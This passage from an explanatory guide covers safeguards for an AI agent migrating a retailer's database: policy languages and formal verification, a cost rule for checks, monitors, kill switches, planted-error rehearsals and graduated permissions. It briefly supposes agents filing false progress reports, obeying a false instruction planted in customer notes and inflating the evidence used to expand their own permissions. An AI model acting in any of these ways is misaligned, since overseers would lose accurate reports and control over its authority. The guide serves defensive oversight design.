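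AWS released a language for such rules, Dogwood, in summer 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's rules can require an earlier approval, count actions or keep a running total. They need careful wording. For example, a $5,000 cap on transfers has to count transfers when the agent requests them, because a cap that counts only completed transfers would allow three simultaneous requests for $2,000 each. AWS's tools for proving facts about its simpler rules don't work on Dogwood's rules.

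Dogwood rules in AWS's service look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The retailer can't use one to cap the records exported over the whole three days, and would have to keep that count in the database. If staff change one of these rules during the migration, AWS ends the session and the next session starts with an empty history, so the administrator would have to repeat any approval that was still needed.

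Fixed checks can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden actions raised an agent's success rate on a benchmark, because some of those actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible. In the migration, rejecting a faulty batch on the first day means much less rework than finding it on the third.

### Greenlight and what it proves

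Greenlight, which AWS launched in preview on 1 December 2026, uses logic to check an agent's rules before the agent starts work. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that a language model drafts the rules from material the customer selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and routes to resources the agent should not reach. Before approving a new rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the harness, where the agent cannot change them.

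A proof here means that no counterexample exists. *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, who explains this using an airline's agent with a fixed set of actions, such as cancelling, refunding or changing a ticket. Logic can establish whether any combination of those actions leaves a passenger stranded, whereas testing covers only the combinations someone tried.

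This kind of analysis finds mistakes that people easily overlook. In one of AWS's examples, one rule allows refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first has no effect. In another example, someone adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The rule looks stricter, but it now allows orders that it used to block.

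Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said that the logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. But in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice says that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has described, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. For example, the retailer could prove that its agent writes only to the new database, but the agent could still write every customer's address into the wrong row. Firms such as Delta Air Lines were still planning to use Greenlight when it launched, so there is no evidence yet of how many incidents it prevents.

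### What rules cannot express

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a check can enforce if it has to decide before each action. The check must be able to recognise a violation when it happens, from the facts and history available to it. A daily spending cap meets this condition, and so does "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" meets it only in part, because something has to judge whether a message contains personal data, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

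No such check can enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as "every payment is followed by a confirmation". The confirmation hasn't happened yet when the agent requests the payment, so the check could block a payment that would have been confirmed or allow one that never will be. The retailer's rule that every order placed during the copying must eventually reach the new database has the same problem. The retailer can get the same protection by forbidding the switch while any order is missing from the new database, which a program can check.

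Companies also have to turn policies written in ordinary language into exact rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as an unsolved problem. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had language models draft rules and criticise the drafts. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. Someone who knows the policy still has to confirm that each rule matches the policy's intended meaning.

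*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of formal rules depended as much on the contents of the record they were checked against as on what the rules could express, and that outsiders can influence some of those contents. An approval for the switch should therefore come from the retailer's login system, which identifies the administrator, rather than from the text of an email.

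### When does a check pay?

Let *p* be the chance that an action causes harm and *L* the loss if it does. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A check that catches a share *d* of the harm reduces this to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). But the check costs *c* to carry out, and it has a chance *f* of blocking a harmless action, at a cost of *b*. It pays if the total is lower with the check than without it:

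*p* × *L* > *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c* + *f* × *b*

This simplifies to:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + *f* × *b*

The table applies the rule to two actions, with invented but plausible figures:

| | Automatic review of a routine file edit | Administrator's review before deleting a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss (*L*) | £10 | £500,000 |
| Share of harm caught (*d*) | 80% | 80% |
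| Cost of checking (*c*) | 1p | £30 |
| Chance of a false block (*f*) | 0.4% | 10% |
| Cost of a false block (*b*) | £2 | £200 |
| Expected saving (*p* × *L* × *d*) | 0.8p | £4,000 |
| Expected cost (*c* + *f* × *b*) | 1.8p | £50 |

Reviewing the edit costs more than twice what it saves, which supports letting most edits in a project folder through, as auto mode does. Reviewing the deletion, however, saves 80 times its cost.

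If another check comes first, *p* and *d* have to describe the harm that remains after it. Suppose an automatic reviewer has already stopped 83% of mistaken deletions. The administrator's review is still worth £680 if she catches 80% of the rest. If she tends to miss the same cases as the automatic reviewer and catches only 5% of the rest, her review is worth about £43, less than its £50 cost.

Reducing the loss can also make a check unnecessary. If the retailer keeps a tested backup on another system, a mistaken deletion might cost £2,000 in lost sales instead of £500,000. The administrator's review would then save £16 on average, and her time would be better spent elsewhere.

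### Where the estimates are weakest

A company can measure *c* and *f* by timing its checks and counting mistaken refusals. The loss from a false block is less certain, since one at midnight might delay the migration until morning. The share of harm caught is usually estimated from planted errors, which may be easier to spot than real ones. Ray adds that an agent may propose different actions after a refusal, so error rates measured on fixed examples are not enough to predict how a check will perform in use.

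The chance and size of a rare disaster are the least reliable estimates, because no retailer has deleted enough production databases to measure how often deletion causes harm. The rule can still help by showing how accurate the estimate has to be. With the other figures as in the table, reviewing a deletion is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 8,000. An administrator who can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500 should therefore review the deletion, since both are above that threshold.

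The rule is also less reliable when harm is irreversible. It relies on gains and losses averaging out over many actions, but a bankrupt company can't keep operating until they do. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a £1 million loss that would close the company, and a check that catches 90% of such cases costs £150. The check saves only £90 on average, so the rule rejects it. But over 1,000 such actions, the check reduces the company's chance of closing from 9.5% to 1%, and its owners could reasonably pay £150 per action for that.

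The loss may also fall on people who had no say in the decision. If the agent leaks two million customers' details, the retailer may bear only a small part of the harm. For such actions, a company does better to forbid the action or make it reversible first, and to use the cost rule only to choose among the remaining checks.

### Setting up the migration

The retailer could set its safeguards as follows:

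| Safeguard | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read the old database, write to the new one and contact no other server. Its credentials expire after three days. |
| Fixed checks | The agent copies 40 batches of 50,000 records. A program compares each copy with the original before the next batch starts. |
| Reviewer | A supervising agent judges every command that would change the new database's structure, access rights or network settings. |
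| Monitor | Every hour, another supervising agent reads the run so far and looks for exposed data, forgotten instructions and false progress reports. |
| Person | The administrator decides about records that don't fit, the switch to the new database, any restart after a stop and the deletion of the old database. |

The administrator's decisions all depend on knowledge or authority that the software lacks. Suppose 1,200 customers have no postcode and the new database requires one. The agent could drop their records, invent a value or leave the field blank. Only someone at the retailer would know whether those customers have outstanding refunds.

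The switch needs the most preparation because the migration is hard to undo afterward. Once customers place orders in the new database, going back to the old one would lose those orders. The retailer can avoid this by copying each new order back to the old database for a month. Before she approves the switch, the administrator should see the number of mismatched records, the results of some test orders and the plan for going back. She deletes the old database herself when the month is over, so the agent never needs permission to delete it.

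Any engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. The engineer does this by withdrawing the credentials of the agent and any subagents, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if it obeys. The database then cancels the unfinished batch. If nobody answers a serious alert within 15 minutes, the system withdraws the credentials automatically. Stopping the agent during the copying does little harm, because the website still runs on the old database. During the switch, freezing everything could leave the website down, so the engineer needs a prepared command that returns the website to the old database.

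### Testing with planted errors

Before the migration, the retailer can rehearse it on a copy filled with invented customers and plant errors for the safeguards to find. Staff could remove 1% of the records from one batch, put a false instruction in a customer's notes, have the agent request access for an outside server, or present an expired approval. They should also plant harmless actions that look suspicious, to measure false alarms, and trigger one serious alert at night to test whether anyone responds.

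Each layer needs its own test, because if the permissions stop every planted error, the retailer can't tell whether the reviewer works or is even switched on. Staff can safely loosen the permissions on the copy and see what the reviewer catches. AWS's service can also run rules about earlier actions in a trial mode, which records the actions those rules would have blocked but lets them through.

The rules themselves may contain errors. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that having a set of rules does not prove the policy is complete, and recommends mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone deliberately breaks a rule, for example by deleting the batch limit, and checks whether any of the other tests fail. If they all still pass, none of them was testing that limit.

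Passing a rehearsal is moderate evidence at best that the safeguards work. If they catch all of 20 planted errors, their miss rate on similar errors could still be as high as 14%. Rehearsals may be most useful for finding major faults, such as an alert that goes to an employee who has left.

### Earning more freedom

In IT Brew's *AI agents in the tech stack need a diversity of management tactics*, Michael Leland of the software company Island compares an agent to an intern, whom a company trains, restricts, and slowly gives more freedom as they prove reliable. Two recent proposals grant this freedom separately for each skill instead of to the agent as a whole. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent might assess potential customers by itself but stay at a much lower level of trust for negotiating contracts. Under *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent needs both evidence of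 competence and a person's recorded permission to move up a level, but the system moves it down automatically if its work gets worse.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add a ceiling on the agent's permissions. The user sets the ceiling when granting permission, and only the user can change it. Good performance can activate more of the permissions below the ceiling but can't raise it. Zhang and Zhang point out that the agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results and logs, so without a ceiling it would influence how far its own permissions expand. The retailer's agent might start with batches of 10,000 records and later be allowed batches of 50,000, but no number of successful batches would let it delete the old database.

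The cost rule shows why a clean record justifies giving an agent some freedoms but not others. Success lowers the estimate of *p* but doesn't change *L*. The administrator's review costs more than it saves only if the agent's chance of a harmful deletion is below 1 in 8,000. To show that, the retailer would need about 24,000 deletions without a mistake, which it will never have. File edits are frequent and mistakes in them do little damage, so an agent can build up a useful record in weeks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse and permissions that vary with the risk in fields such as healthcare.

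A clean record is evidence mainly about the conditions in which the agent earned it. Forty good batches rule out a failure rate above about 7% for copying, but they are almost no evidence about the switch, which the agent has never performed. If a reviewer was watching, the record reflects the reviewer's work as well as the agent's, so the retailer should count every harmful action the agent attempted, including those the reviewer blocked. Passi and Singh observe that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. A company that relaxes its checks should therefore keep planting errors in the remaining ones to test whether reviewers catch them.

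A new model can invalidate the record altogether, since it may be better on average but worse in some respects, as GPT-6 Astra was. Zhang and Zhang list other changes that warrant reassessment, including new tools, instructions, credentials, subagents and stored memories. A change of task, such as moving from testing to live use, can matter even if the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that current evidence should continuously justify an agent's authority.

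Starting again after every small change would be wasteful, so the reset should depend on what the agent can damage. If only a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions has been corrected, the retailer could carry on. If the model has changed, the retailer should return the agent to its starting permissions, repeat the tests with planted errors, and restore each permission only when the new version has passed the relevant tests. It should also keep the same model version for the three days of the migration. If the supplier replaces the model anyway, the system should withdraw write access at the end of the current batch and leave the website on the old database until the tests are done.
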